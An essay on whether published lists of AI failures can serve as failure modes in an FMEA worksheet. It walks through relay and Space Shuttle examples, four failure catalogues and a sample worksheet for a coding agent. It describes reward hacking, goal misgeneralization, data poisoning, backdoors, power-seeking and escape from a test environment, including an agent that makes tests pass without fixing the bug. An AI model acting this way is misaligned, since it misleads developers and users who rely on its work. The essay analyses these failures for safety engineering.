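# Can lists of known AI alignment failures fill the failure-mode column of an FMEA worksheet?

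## What an FMEA worksheet needs, and what a trained network does not supply

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how the parts of a system can fail and what each failure would lead to. They record the results in a worksheet, where each row lists one item (a part, function or process step), one way it can fail, and the causes and consequences of that failure. Formal procedures of this kind date from the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry began to demand them. Carmakers, shipbuilders and armed forces later adopted them.

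Some analysts have tried to extend FMEA to AI systems built on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training program sets by repeated small corrections. No engineer decides what any one weight is for, so the analyst has no parts list and gets stuck at the "failure mode" column. One option is to fill the column from published lists of things that AI systems have done wrong. Whether that is legitimate depends on what the column is for in ordinary engineering.

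### The worksheet and one row of it

Many worksheets follow the layout in MIL-STD-1629A, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The department withdrew the standard in August 1998, but its column headings are still in use. A ballast-system example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance uses them with small changes, and *FMEA Construction*, a guide from the software company PTC, covers each one.

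A row starts with the item and its function, a short statement of what the item is supposed to do. The failure mode is the way the item fails to do it. The failure cause is whatever produces the failure mode, such as a design defect, wear or misuse. The failure effect is what the failure mode leads to, and the analyst records it for the item itself (the local effect), the assembly that contains the item, and the complete system (the end effect). Teams can lose a lot of time debating whether an event is a mode, a cause or an effect. To avoid this, PTC recommends writing the failure mode as the negative of the function. For example, if the item is supposed to heat, the failure mode is that it does not heat.

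To help analysts find every failure mode, the Department of Defense gave them a short checklist to try against each output of each item. It lists operating too early, failing to operate on time, operating intermittently, failing to stop on time, losing output during operation, and giving a degraded output. The last entry is any other failure condition peculiar to the system, so the checklist is open-ended even for hardware.

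The remaining columns record the failure's severity, how an operator would notice it, what already limits its effect, and what the designers should change. Severity has four categories, from catastrophic (possible death or loss of the whole system) down to minor (an unscheduled repair), and the analyst judges it by the worst potential consequence. ReliaSoft's *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* describes two common methods for ranking the rows. In the first, the team scores severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how easily it escapes notice) from 1 to 10 each, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. The second, criticality analysis, uses failure rates.

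Suppose a factory heats a tank of liquid with an electric element, and a temperature controller turns the element on and off through a relay. A relay is a switch controlled by a small electric current. Current through a coil pulls two contacts together, and a spring pulls them apart when the current stops. One row of the worksheet could read as follows.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Relay in the heater control unit |
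| Function | Connects the heating element to the power supply when the controller energises the coil, and disconnects it when the controller cuts the coil current |
| Failure mode | Fails to open: the contacts stay closed after the controller has cut the coil current |
| Failure causes | Arcing has welded the contacts together; the return spring has broken |
| Operating phase | Normal heating, when the liquid reaches its set temperature |
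| Local effect | Current continues to flow through the contacts |
| Effect at the next level | The control unit cannot turn the heating element off |
| End effect | The liquid boils away and the element wrecks the tank |
| Detection | No alarm; an operator may notice the temperature reading |
| Existing protection | None |
| Severity | Critical (major property damage) |
| Occurrence | 0.001 expected in 1,000 hours of operation |
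| Action | Add an independent thermal cut-out in series with the relay |

A team that preferred scores might give this row 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which multiply to a risk priority number of 144 out of a possible 1,000.

The row has one failure mode with two causes, welded contacts and a broken spring. The causes need different remedies, but from outside the relay they are the same event with the same consequences. Grouping them under one failure mode keeps the worksheet to a manageable size. A relay can stick for many reasons, which depend on metallurgy, load and age, but a relay with two duties (close on command, open on command) can fail at them in only a few ways. The failure mode is also definite enough to test for, and the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for relays with mechanically linked contacts, IEC (2015), has a test procedure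 for this failure to open.

Real worksheets work the same way at greater length. In the *Independent Orbiter Assessment* (1987), a review of the Space Shuttle's failure analyses, one row concerns a switch that controls a propellant valve. If one set of the switch's contacts fails closed, the crew may be unable to reopen the valve by switch or by computer command. In some aborted flights, they might then fail to expel enough propellant to keep the orbiter's centre of gravity within safe bounds. Each step in this chain is a statement about a particular item that an engineer can check against a drawing.

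### Where hardware failure modes come from

Engineers can usually look up an entry such as "fails to open" instead of inventing it. The Reliability Analysis Center's handbook *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions* (1991) lists the failure modes of each type of part. It gives each mode a ratio, which is the share of the part's failures that take that form, so the ratios for one part sum to one. For a hydraulic valve, the ratios are 0.77 for leaking, 0.12 for sticking closed and 0.11 for sticking open. For a fuse, they are 0.49 for failing to open, 0.43 for opening slowly and 0.08 for opening prematurely.

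The successor volume, Quanterion's *Failure Mode/Mechanism Distributions 2016* (2015), added more than 990,000 records to the 98,000 in the previous edition. Engineers also reuse the older figures. A component table in PTC's software documentation gives aerials the same three failure modes, in the same proportions, as the 1991 handbook gives antennas. Standards bodies maintain related lists of component faults. A draft revision of a machine-safety standard, ISO (2026), adds guidance on well-tried components and a table of transmission errors.

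The data behind these handbooks are less tidy than the totals suggest. They come largely from repair technicians and earlier reports, and mix failure modes with failure mechanisms, the physical processes behind them. For one kind of digital chip, the Reliability Analysis Center had records of outputs stuck high (38.4%), open circuits (18.7%) and short circuits (12.0%), along with drift, cracking, electrical overstress and erroneous output. It kept the first three as failure modes and dropped the rest. Those three added up to only 69.1%, so it scaled them up to 55.6%, 27.1% and 17.3% to bring the total to 100%.

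The sample entry for actuators, devices that move something on command, shows how much this procedure can remove. Quanterion started with 33 recorded failures and set aside those of unknown type, those that came from misuse or poor workmanship, and a group of rare ones, which left 16. The published ratios sum to 100%, apart from rounding, but they describe fewer than half of the recorded failures. Quanterion also uses at most seven classes, because it considers a longer list impractical for this kind of analysis. Two of the five remaining entries for actuators, "worn" and "aged/deteriorated", are arguably mechanisms, so an analyst who needs a pure list of failure modes would have to delete them and rescale the ratios again.

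The relay entry also needs careful reading. The 1991 ratios are 0.55 for "fails to trip", 0.26 for "spurious trip" and 0.19 for "short". The entry has no separate line for a relay that fails to open, and the compilers merged "fails to close" into "fails to trip". An engineer analysing the heated tank would have to find out how the original sources used these terms, or use judgement.

The same handbook has an entry for software, which is closer to AI than the other entries. It lists design changes (0.46), design errors (0.41), user error (0.07) and documentation error (0.06), and the figures sum to one like all the others. But these categories are causes of failure and don't describe what the software does when it fails. An analyst who copied them into a worksheet would fill the failure-mode column with causes. The Department of Defense had avoided this problem by stating that its standard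 did not apply to software.

### The criticality number

The mode ratio exists so that engineers can divide a part's failure rate among its failure modes. The formula for the criticality number of one failure mode is

C = β · α · λ · t

where

- C is the number of losses of a given severity that the analyst expects from this failure mode during the operating period;
- β is the probability that the loss follows, given that the failure mode has occurred (1 for a certain loss, 0 for no effect);
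- α is the mode ratio;
- λ is the failure rate of the part, from all its failure modes together;
- t is the operating time, in hours or in cycles.

For the relay, β = 1 because nothing in the present design would stop the tank from overheating. Assuming a round figure of 0.5 for α, a failure rate λ of 2 per million hours, and an operating time t of 1,000 hours, C = 1 × 0.5 × 0.000002 × 1,000 = 0.001. A factory with a thousand such tanks should expect to lose about one every 1,000 hours of operation. Adding the thermal cut-out would not change how often the relay sticks, but if the cut-out works 99 times in 100, β drops to 0.01 and C to 0.00001. The criticality number for the whole item is the sum of the numbers for all its failure modes of the same severity.

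The Department of Defense warned that these numbers rest on subjective judgements and that engineers should read them only as indications of relative priority. A second weakness matters more for AI. Without rescaling, the mode ratios sum to one only if the analyst has listed every failure mode and counted each failure under a single mode. Rescaling makes the column sum to one regardless, so a correct total is no evidence that the list is complete. If the analyst of the heated tank forgot that relays can stick closed, rescaling would assign the missing half of the failure rate to the remaining modes. The column would still sum to one, but the worksheet would omit the only route to a wrecked tank.

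### Levels of a system

A system has levels, with parts making up assemblies, assemblies making up subsystems, and so on to the complete product. The Department of Defense calls these "indenture levels" and has the analyst state the levels at which the worksheet starts and stops. Another volume of the Shuttle review, NASA's *Independent Orbiter Assessment* (1987), has a worksheet for one quarter-watt resistor that fails open. Its heading places the resistor in a propellant-tank isolation valve, and the valve in the subsystem that stores and distributes propellant.

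The worksheets for different levels are linked because an effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. On the relay's worksheet, "the control unit cannot turn the heating element off" is an effect. On the heating plant's worksheet, which lists the control unit as an item, it is a failure mode, with the stuck relay as its cause and the boiling tank as its effect. One level further up, where the item is the whole heating plant, the boiling tank is the failure mode and the factory's lost production is the effect.

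Engineers therefore need to know which item a row is about before they can tell whether an event is a failure mode. Where they cannot identify separate pieces of hardware, they may use functions as items (a functional FMEA), and in manufacturing they use the steps in making a product (a process FMEA). In each case, they list the items before asking how those items fail.

### Why weights, neurons and layers do not serve as items

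Engineers can break down a system that contains AI into components, each with its own row in the worksheet. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), for example, reproduces a design for a self-driving car in which the perception subsystem alone has eight separate vision components. The breakdown stops inside a trained component because its parts have no specifications. Every component in a conventional system has a written statement of its function. A learned component as a whole has a set of training examples instead, and the National Academies point out that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible input. A single weight, a neuron (a unit that combines many weighted inputs into one output) or a layer of neurons has no specification at all. Researchers may find out afterwards what a neuron responds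 to, but a description of what it does is not a requirement that it could fail to meet. An analyst also can't cut the network into arbitrary pieces and treat these as the items. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that engineers treat networks as monolithic, and examines when one splits into meaningful parts. A split can leave overall accuracy intact and still change the network's behaviour on inputs close to the boundary between two classes. Some trained networks pass the paper's stricter test, and their parts then make verification easier to scale. The obstacle may therefore not be permanent, but someone would have to remove it for each model separately.

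The other obstacle is that these elements do not break the way a relay does, except when the hardware running them fails. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) treats the network as a distributed system whose neurons fail independently, and notes that designers rarely use the minimum number of neurons, so there is some spare capacity. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) started from the idea that a reliability model needs defined failure modes with known impacts, found the elements too interdependent for that, and instead introduced artificial faults and measured the results. This work is useful for chips that may lose a circuit, but it does not cover the failures that worry people about AI, in which every weight has exactly the value that training gave it and the network still does something harmful. Removing a neuron may have no visible effect, and a network may misbehave without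 having a faulty neuron. A worksheet with a row for each neuron would be enormous and still would not list the misbehaviour.

### Why a safety case needs the column

Other people depend on the failure-mode column, above all those who have to write or review a safety case, so leaving it empty and relying on tests would be a problem. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires developers to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. One of those claims has to be that the developers have looked for the ways the system could cause harm and have not missed any that matter, because otherwise the argument covers only the dangers somebody happened to think of.

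For hardware, an FMEA gives this claim a basis that a reviewer can examine. The reviewer checks the worksheet against the drawings to see that every item has rows, and against a handbook to see that each item's known failure modes are listed. This procedure can miss failure modes. After the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA had a contractor, McDonnell Douglas, check the orbiter's failure analysis for completeness and accuracy. Its most important finding in the orbiter was an autopilot push-button that could stick. NASA judged that the worst case was loss of the crew and vehicle, if the microwave landing system was not active at the time. Nobody had known of this failure mode, despite years of flights and a great deal of analysis. The reviewers could find it because the button was an item and a button can fail in only a few ways. NASA then directed Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, to add the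 failure mode to the worksheets and change the software to bypass a stuck switch.

A reviewer of a trained network cannot do either check, because no drawing shows the network's items and no handbook lists their failure modes.

A growing number of published lists describe AI failures. Some collect cases of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Others collect cases of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, even though its training feedback was correct. Microsoft has published taxonomies of failure modes in AI systems, and the MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from many earlier classifications. An analyst could easily copy these entries, some of which are already called "failure modes", but would still have to decide whether they belong in the column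 where a relay's entry might be "fails to open" and, if so, what to enter in the item column.

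## What the catalogues contain and how they were made

Nobody compiled these lists for an FMEA. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, began the specification-gaming list as a resource for AI safety research and also used it to show people how hard the problem is. The goal misgeneralization cases come mostly from experiments. Researchers at Microsoft and Harvard wrote their taxonomy so that engineers, lawyers and policymakers could use the same terms, and a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built its repository from other people's classifications. An entry can therefore be an experimental result in one catalogue and a category from someone else's classification in another, and an analyst needs to know which kind it is before copying it into a worksheet.

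### Krakovna's specification-gaming list

Krakovna published the list in April 2018 with 30 examples from several older collections. Anyone can propose an addition through an online form, and Krakovna decides what goes in and edits the summaries. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reported that the list had grown to about 60 examples.

Many of the examples involve reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program learns to choose actions that earn it more numerical reward. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down instead. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers added rewards for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.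 In another example, human evaluators scored a simulated hand through a camera, and the hand hovered between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the task specification, which they take to include the training environment, rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

A behaviour has to be a clear hack to get into the list. A robot that hooks its legs together and slides along the ground by exploiting a simulator bug qualifies, but one that walks badly doesn't. The rule can be hard to apply because some unexpected solutions are welcome. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won a game with the help of a widely admired move that no expert had expected. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions. They concede that they have no objective way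 to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable, so the curator has to judge what the designer wanted.

Two copies of the list show how it has changed. The older one, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. Its eight columns are for the title, a description, a video or image, the authors, the original source, a link to that source, the person or list that passed the example on, and another link. One entry describes an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, with a note that this may be a feature of the game rather than a bug.

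The later copy, which somebody posted under the misleading title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries and includes cases from 2023. Krakovna takes submissions continuously, so the live list may be longer. The later copy lacks two of the older copy's entries and adds nine, six of them about language models, the programs behind chatbots. It also splits the description into the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal. Two of its entries follow, in full but reworded.

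| Column | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Aircraft landing | Bing – manipulation |
| Type of system | Evolutionary algorithm (a program that repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best-scoring ones) | Language model |
| Intended goal | Land an aircraft safely | Hold a helpful, engaging and socially acceptable conversation |
| Behaviour | Created forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, for a perfect score | Repeatedly told a user that 16 December 2022 was still to come and that the second Avatar film was not yet out |
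| Misspecified goal | Land with the smallest measured forces on the aircraft | Output the likeliest next word, given the preceding text |
| Source | A 1998 research paper on evolving software | A user's post on Reddit, 2023 |

These columns resemble those of an FMEA. The intended goal looks like a function and the misspecified goal looks like a cause. The resemblance is close for the aircraft, because the scoring rule explains the behaviour. It is weaker for the chatbot, because predicting the next word is the basic training objective of language models in general and so can't explain why this one argued about the date. Some of the newer entries also don't clearly meet the selection rule. For example, Galactica, a language model for scientists, made up papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors, which is hard to distinguish from simply doing the job badly.

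Neither copy has a column for how often a behaviour occurs or how much harm it does. When the list had about 50 entries, Krakovna estimated that the work had taken around ten hours in total, since other people had found and summarised the examples.

Krakovna has found the list useful because people who hear about a single case tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole, which is less convincing after 50 cases. Copying the entries into an FMEA would come close to the response Krakovna argues against, because each row of the worksheet ends with a fix for one failure.

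### The goal misgeneralization cases

Krakovna's spreadsheet links to a companion list of goal misgeneralization cases. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this kind of failure in experiments reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a program stops doing anything sensible in a new situation.

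In their definition, researchers train an agent on a reward R and then change something about its environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little of R because it continues to act capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. To make "appears" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of one run:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

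p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

where

- p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing the goal R would produce this run;
- p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that a "device" d, a rule of behaviour that is not directed at any goal, would produce it;
- η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are the weights that each goal and each device has before anyone sees the run.

A system meets the definition if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs there. In other words, the system fails, and assuming it has a goal explains its behaviour better than assuming it has none. Langosco and colleagues calculated both p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) in a small grid world. For their video-game experiments, they instead proposed a goal that fitted what the agent did.

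The best known of these experiments uses CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right, against a wall. After training, they moved it to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Move right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin" throughout training and was apparently easier to learn. The agent might equally have been heading for the wall, so the researchers ran further tests, which favoured "move right". They also found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels.

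Another experiment shows that whether behavior counts as a failure can depend on what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines, but the same behavior would be a success if the designers had wanted it to collect yellow things.

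Researchers have identified two conditions that must hold for goal misgeneralization to arise. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some substitute goal has to match the intended one in training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, and meeting them doesn't guarantee a failure, so a developer can't use them to predict which systems will fail.

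Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) extended the collection beyond reinforcement learning in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten example dialogues in which the model had to evaluate an expression with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking the user for their values. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Every example had included a question, so the examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least once".

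One of the other cases arose without anyone trying to produce it, which makes it closer to how such a failure would occur in practice than a game that researchers have modified to provoke one. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though it could observe the negative reward it was getting.

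Shah and colleagues invited submissions of further cases through a public spreadsheet. They also called for research into how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. The collection shows that the failure can happen, and in some cases how to bring it about, but it contains no failure rates.

*AGI safety course workbook*, Shah and Krakovna's teaching material for a DeepMind course, distinguishes the two lists by asking whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system acts competently towards a goal. If both answers are yes, the failure is specification gaming. If the data was correct but the system still acts competently towards a goal, it is goal misgeneralization, and if both answers are no, it is a failure of capability. Students classify examples, such as a language model that gives a user detailed instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house, and may answer "it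 depends" when they don't have enough information. An analyst who has a model but not its training data will often lack that information too.

### Microsoft and Harvard's taxonomy

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) presents a taxonomy that Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues drafted, tried out with teams across Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards bodies and governments, and then revised. They wrote it because researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on how attackers can make machine learning fail, and practitioners couldn't keep up, let alone lawyers and policymakers. Of the four catalogues, this one has the clearest engineering use. Microsoft changed its software development process so that engineers who build machine-learning systems have a threat model to work through before release, and a separate document rates the seriousness of each vulnerability.

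One entry is a class of failure, with a short definition and an illustration from the research literature. Eleven of the 17 classes are intentional, meaning that an attacker causes them:

- altering an input to get a chosen response;
- contaminating the training data;
- recovering private features from the model's answers;
- finding out whether a given record was in the training data;
- copying a model by querying it;
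- repurposing a model for a task its makers did not intend;
- making physical objects that fool a model, such as special glasses that defeat face recognition;
- recovering a customer's training data, as a malicious provider;
- tampering with models that other developers download;
- planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave;
- exploiting ordinary bugs in the surrounding software.

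For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues record what it compromises (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and whether the attacker breaks the usual rules of access. They illustrate data contamination with a study of a system that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When researchers made 8% of the training data malicious, the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

In the other six classes there is no attacker, and the system produces what the authors call a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

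| Unintentional failure | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system trained by reward acts in unintended ways because the stated reward differs from the true one | A link to Krakovna's list |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot told to move a box knocks over a vase in its path |
| Distributional shifts | The system cannot adapt when the environment changes | Agents that had learned to avoid lava failed to avoid it after researchers moved it slightly |
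| Natural adversarial examples | The system gets an input wrong although nobody has altered it | Testers search for difficult inputs and find ones that confuse the model |
| Common corruption | The system cannot handle everyday distortions such as tilting, zooming or noise | Image recognition gets markedly worse in fog or altered brightness |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody has tested the system in the realistic conditions it is meant for | Developers prepare for a doctored stop sign and forget that the wind may knock one down |

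These six are not all the same kind of failure. Incomplete testing is a lapse by the developers, and a system can suffer from it without ever misbehaving. Krakovna's entire list is used to illustrate a single row, the one on reward hacking. The column for what each failure compromises says "safety of the system" in all six rows, which would not help an analyst tell a minor failure from a catastrophic one.

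Siva Kumar and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a "living document" that may not be complete, and promise to update it as people discover more failure modes. They prescribe no technical remedies because defences depend on the scenario. In 2025, Microsoft published a separate taxonomy for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

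The largest of the four catalogues, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Its compilers observed none of the failures themselves. They complained that researchers, policymakers and companies use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem, and they wanted a common reference for discussing, auditing and governing AI.

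Researchers built the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository from a systematic search. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, they retrieved more than 17,000 records and ended up with 43 frameworks. They also asked the frameworks' authors what was missing and followed citations both backward and forward. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) dates that version to August 2024, with about 770 categories of risk, and lists three expansions since. The public can suggest additions through a feedback form, and the team reviews the suggestions regularly.

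Each entry in the database describes a risk as another author presented it and gives the quotation and page number, so readers can trace it to its source. The team's earlier preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), explains that they coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation. Any vagueness in the source therefore passes into the database. The sources also vary in kind. The nine frameworks that the team added in December 2025 include a classification of 499 publicly reported incidents and a research agenda with 18 unsolved challenges.

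The team could not fit everything into a single classification because some sources had broad categories, such as "Diffusion of responsibility", and others had narrow ones, such as "Noisy Training Data", with no way to map one onto the other. It applied two classifications to the entries instead.

The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. An engineer would expect a much more specific entry in the cause column of a worksheet, such as "return spring has broken". Many sources did not give even the taxonomy's basic details, so in the 2025 revision of the preprint, which covered 1,612 risks, the team coded 20% as "other" for the entity responsible, 31% for intent and 25% for timing.

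The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxicity;
2. privacy and security;
3. misinformation;
4. malicious actors and misuse;
5. human-computer interaction;
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms;
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The domains divide into 24 subdomains, many of which an FMEA of a model would not cover, such as governance failure (6.5) and the welfare and rights of AI systems (7.5).

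An analyst interested in alignment would go to subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It covers AI systems whose behaviour goes against ethical norms or against what people want and value, especially the people who build or use those systems. According to the description, humans may introduce such behaviour during design and development, for instance through reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, and the AI may then use dangerous capabilities such as manipulation and deception to seek power, spread copies of itself or achieve other goals. In FMEA terms, this one description contains causes, a failure mode and effects. The subdomain accounts for 7% of the 1,612 risks, or roughly 110 entries.

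The repository records neither the likelihood of a risk nor its impact. Slattery and colleagues suggest that users who want to set priorities could combine the taxonomy with expert ratings. The repository's percentages measure how often a subject appears in the source frameworks, so they can't replace those ratings, even though they resemble the mode ratios in a reliability handbook. The 7% for subdomain 7.1 would rise if several more groups published papers about misaligned AI, even if no AI system had behaved any differently.

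### The unit of entry in each catalogue

| Catalogue | One entry is | Example | How an entry gets in | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's specification-gaming list | An anecdote, usually about one system on one task | A boat circles to hit the same reward blocks | Someone submits it, and Krakovna judges whether it is a clear hack | 69 in the copy that includes cases from 2023 |
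| Goal misgeneralization cases | A demonstrated case, with the training conditions and the change that exposed the failure | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Researchers produce it in an experiment or submit one they have come across | Four video-game cases in 2021; several more in 2022, then an open spreadsheet |
| *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* | A class of failure | Reward hacking | The authors draw it from the research literature and revise it after consultation | 17 (11 intentional, 6 unintentional) |
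| MIT AI Risk Repository | A sentence or phrase from another taxonomy | "Noisy Training Data" | The team finds a framework by search or suggestion and extracts its risks | 1,725 |

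## View one: treat the whole model as one item and its known misbehaviours as failure modes

The simplest entry for the item column is the model itself. The analyst treats the trained network as a single unit, without assigning functions to its neurons. They write down what the model should do and take the failure modes from catalogued cases of models doing something else. This is a form of functional FMEA, so it is closer to normal practice than it may sound. Researchers have also begun to measure how often particular misbehaviours occur, so analysts can base some of the scores on data instead of guesses.

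### What the standards allow

The Department of Defense describes two approaches to FMEA. In the hardware approach, the analyst lists parts and how each can fail. In the functional approach, the analyst lists the outputs an item should produce and how each can go wrong. Engineers normally choose the functional approach when "hardware items cannot be uniquely identified", or when the system is so complex that they have to work from the top down. According to the chapter *R&M Failure Modes, Effects (and Criticality) Analyses (FMEA/FMECA)* in a British defence manual, the physical approach is likewise for systems whose items engineers can uniquely identify.

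The department also says that if the available descriptions do not reach the intended level of detail, the analyst should start at the lowest level they permit. For a neural network that level is the whole model, because nobody has written a statement of function for anything inside it.

The department's definition of a failure mode also supports this view. It defines a failure mode as the manner in which a failure "is observed", and tells analysts to find failure modes by examining outputs. Each entry in Krakovna's list is an observation of this kind, although critics of the substitution answer that many such behaviours are effects rather than failure modes.

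The 1980 standard excludes software, but the current international standard, IEC 60812, does not. Its British edition, BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software, processes that include human action, and the interfaces between them. It defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs" and adds in a note that the function lost may determine the failure mode. One of its worked examples is the software in a blood sugar calculator.

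Both standards require the analyst to state the function and the limits of acceptable performance before listing any failure modes. "Be a helpful assistant" is too vague a function, because almost any answer could count as a success or a failure. View one therefore works best for a model with a well-defined job.

### Published worksheets

Two publications come close to this view, each from a different side. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, start from the handbook that American and German carmakers share. It lists seven ways for any function to fail:

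- no function;
- partial function;
- degraded function, which gets worse over time;
- intermittent function;
- unintended function;
- exceeding function, which goes above the acceptable threshold;
- delayed function.

Campean and colleagues added an eighth failure mode, early function, and tried the list on a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. They treated the sign-recognition system as a black box with two outputs, the speed limit and the distance to the point where it starts to apply. The distance, in metres, can be too large, which is an exceeding function. The speed limit is one of a fixed set of values, so "exceeding" has no useful meaning for it, and a wrong value counts as a partial function. Drivers of real cars with this feature have complained of missed signs and of harsh braking after the system detected a wrong, low limit.

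This analysis follows the engineers' rule of measuring a failure mode in the same unit as the function. Campean and colleagues also recommend considering failure modes and effects separately, because an analyst who thinks about both at once may judge the effects with bias. Their case study shows that an analyst can enter a trained component as an item in a worksheet without examining its internals. It gives less support to using known misbehaviours as failure modes, because they derived the failure modes from the function and took none from a catalogue of AI failures.

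Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, present an "AI-FMEA" table of failures that AI researchers would recognise. Each of its 12 rows lists a failure mode, its typical causes, signals that could reveal it, and engineering controls. Instead of an item, each row lists one or more of four levels: technical components (1), the loop in which an agent plans and acts (2), the agent's conduct (3), and networks of agents and their governance (4). Four of the rows follow, slightly shortened.

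| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Detection signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution or concept drift | 1 | New users, sensors or policies | More errors on a fixed set of reference cases | Monitoring for drift; targeted re-evaluation |
| Unsound reasoning | 1–2 | Unjustified leaps; invented premises; omitted constraints | Contradictions between repeated runs; actions that do not match the plan | Checks on the reasoning before any action; handing the case to a person |
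| Unsafe actions | 2–3 | Ambiguous operating procedure; excess permissions; mistaken target | Access to credentials; attempts at destructive commands | Minimal permissions; an independent gate for actions; a way to undo them |
| Evaluation-containment failure | 3–4 | Reduced safeguards; an unintended route out of the test environment | Network traffic that crosses the boundary; a change of privileges | Lists of permitted destinations; automatic isolation |

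The table has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection, so nobody could rank its rows. Pan and colleagues explain part of this gap elsewhere in the paper. They use incident accounts to classify causes but don't derive rates from them, because nobody recorded how many times the system did the same job without trouble. Krakovna's list has no rates either, so it can supply the name of a failure mode but not its occurrence score.

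### A worksheet for a coding agent

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to fix bugs. The agent reads a bug report, edits the code and runs the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results for known inputs. The agent's stated function is to fix the reported bug so that all the tests pass, without changing anything else that works.

Four entries from the catalogues adapt easily to this agent. In Krakovna's list, an automatic repair program that had to fix a faulty sorting program made the sorting program output an empty list, which the evaluation accepted as correctly sorted. The later copy of the list includes Galactica's made-up papers. The other two entries are the class "side effects" from Siva Kumar and colleagues and Gopher's pointless question from the goal misgeneralization cases.

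| Failure mode | Catalogue entry | Possible cause | End effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the tests pass without correcting the bug | Sorting program that outputs an empty list | Training rewarded passing tests, whatever the method | The company closes the report and customers still meet the bug | 8 | 8 | 7 | 448 |
| Invents information missing from the report | Galactica's made-up papers | Training rewarded complete answers over admissions of ignorance | Engineers act on a false account of the fault | 7 | 6 | 6 | 252 |
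| Breaks working code elsewhere in the project | Side effects | The reward took no account of other features | A feature fails after the next release | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
| Asks for a detail that the report already contains | Gopher's pointless question | Every training example included a question | The user loses a minute | 2 | 9 | 1 | 18 |

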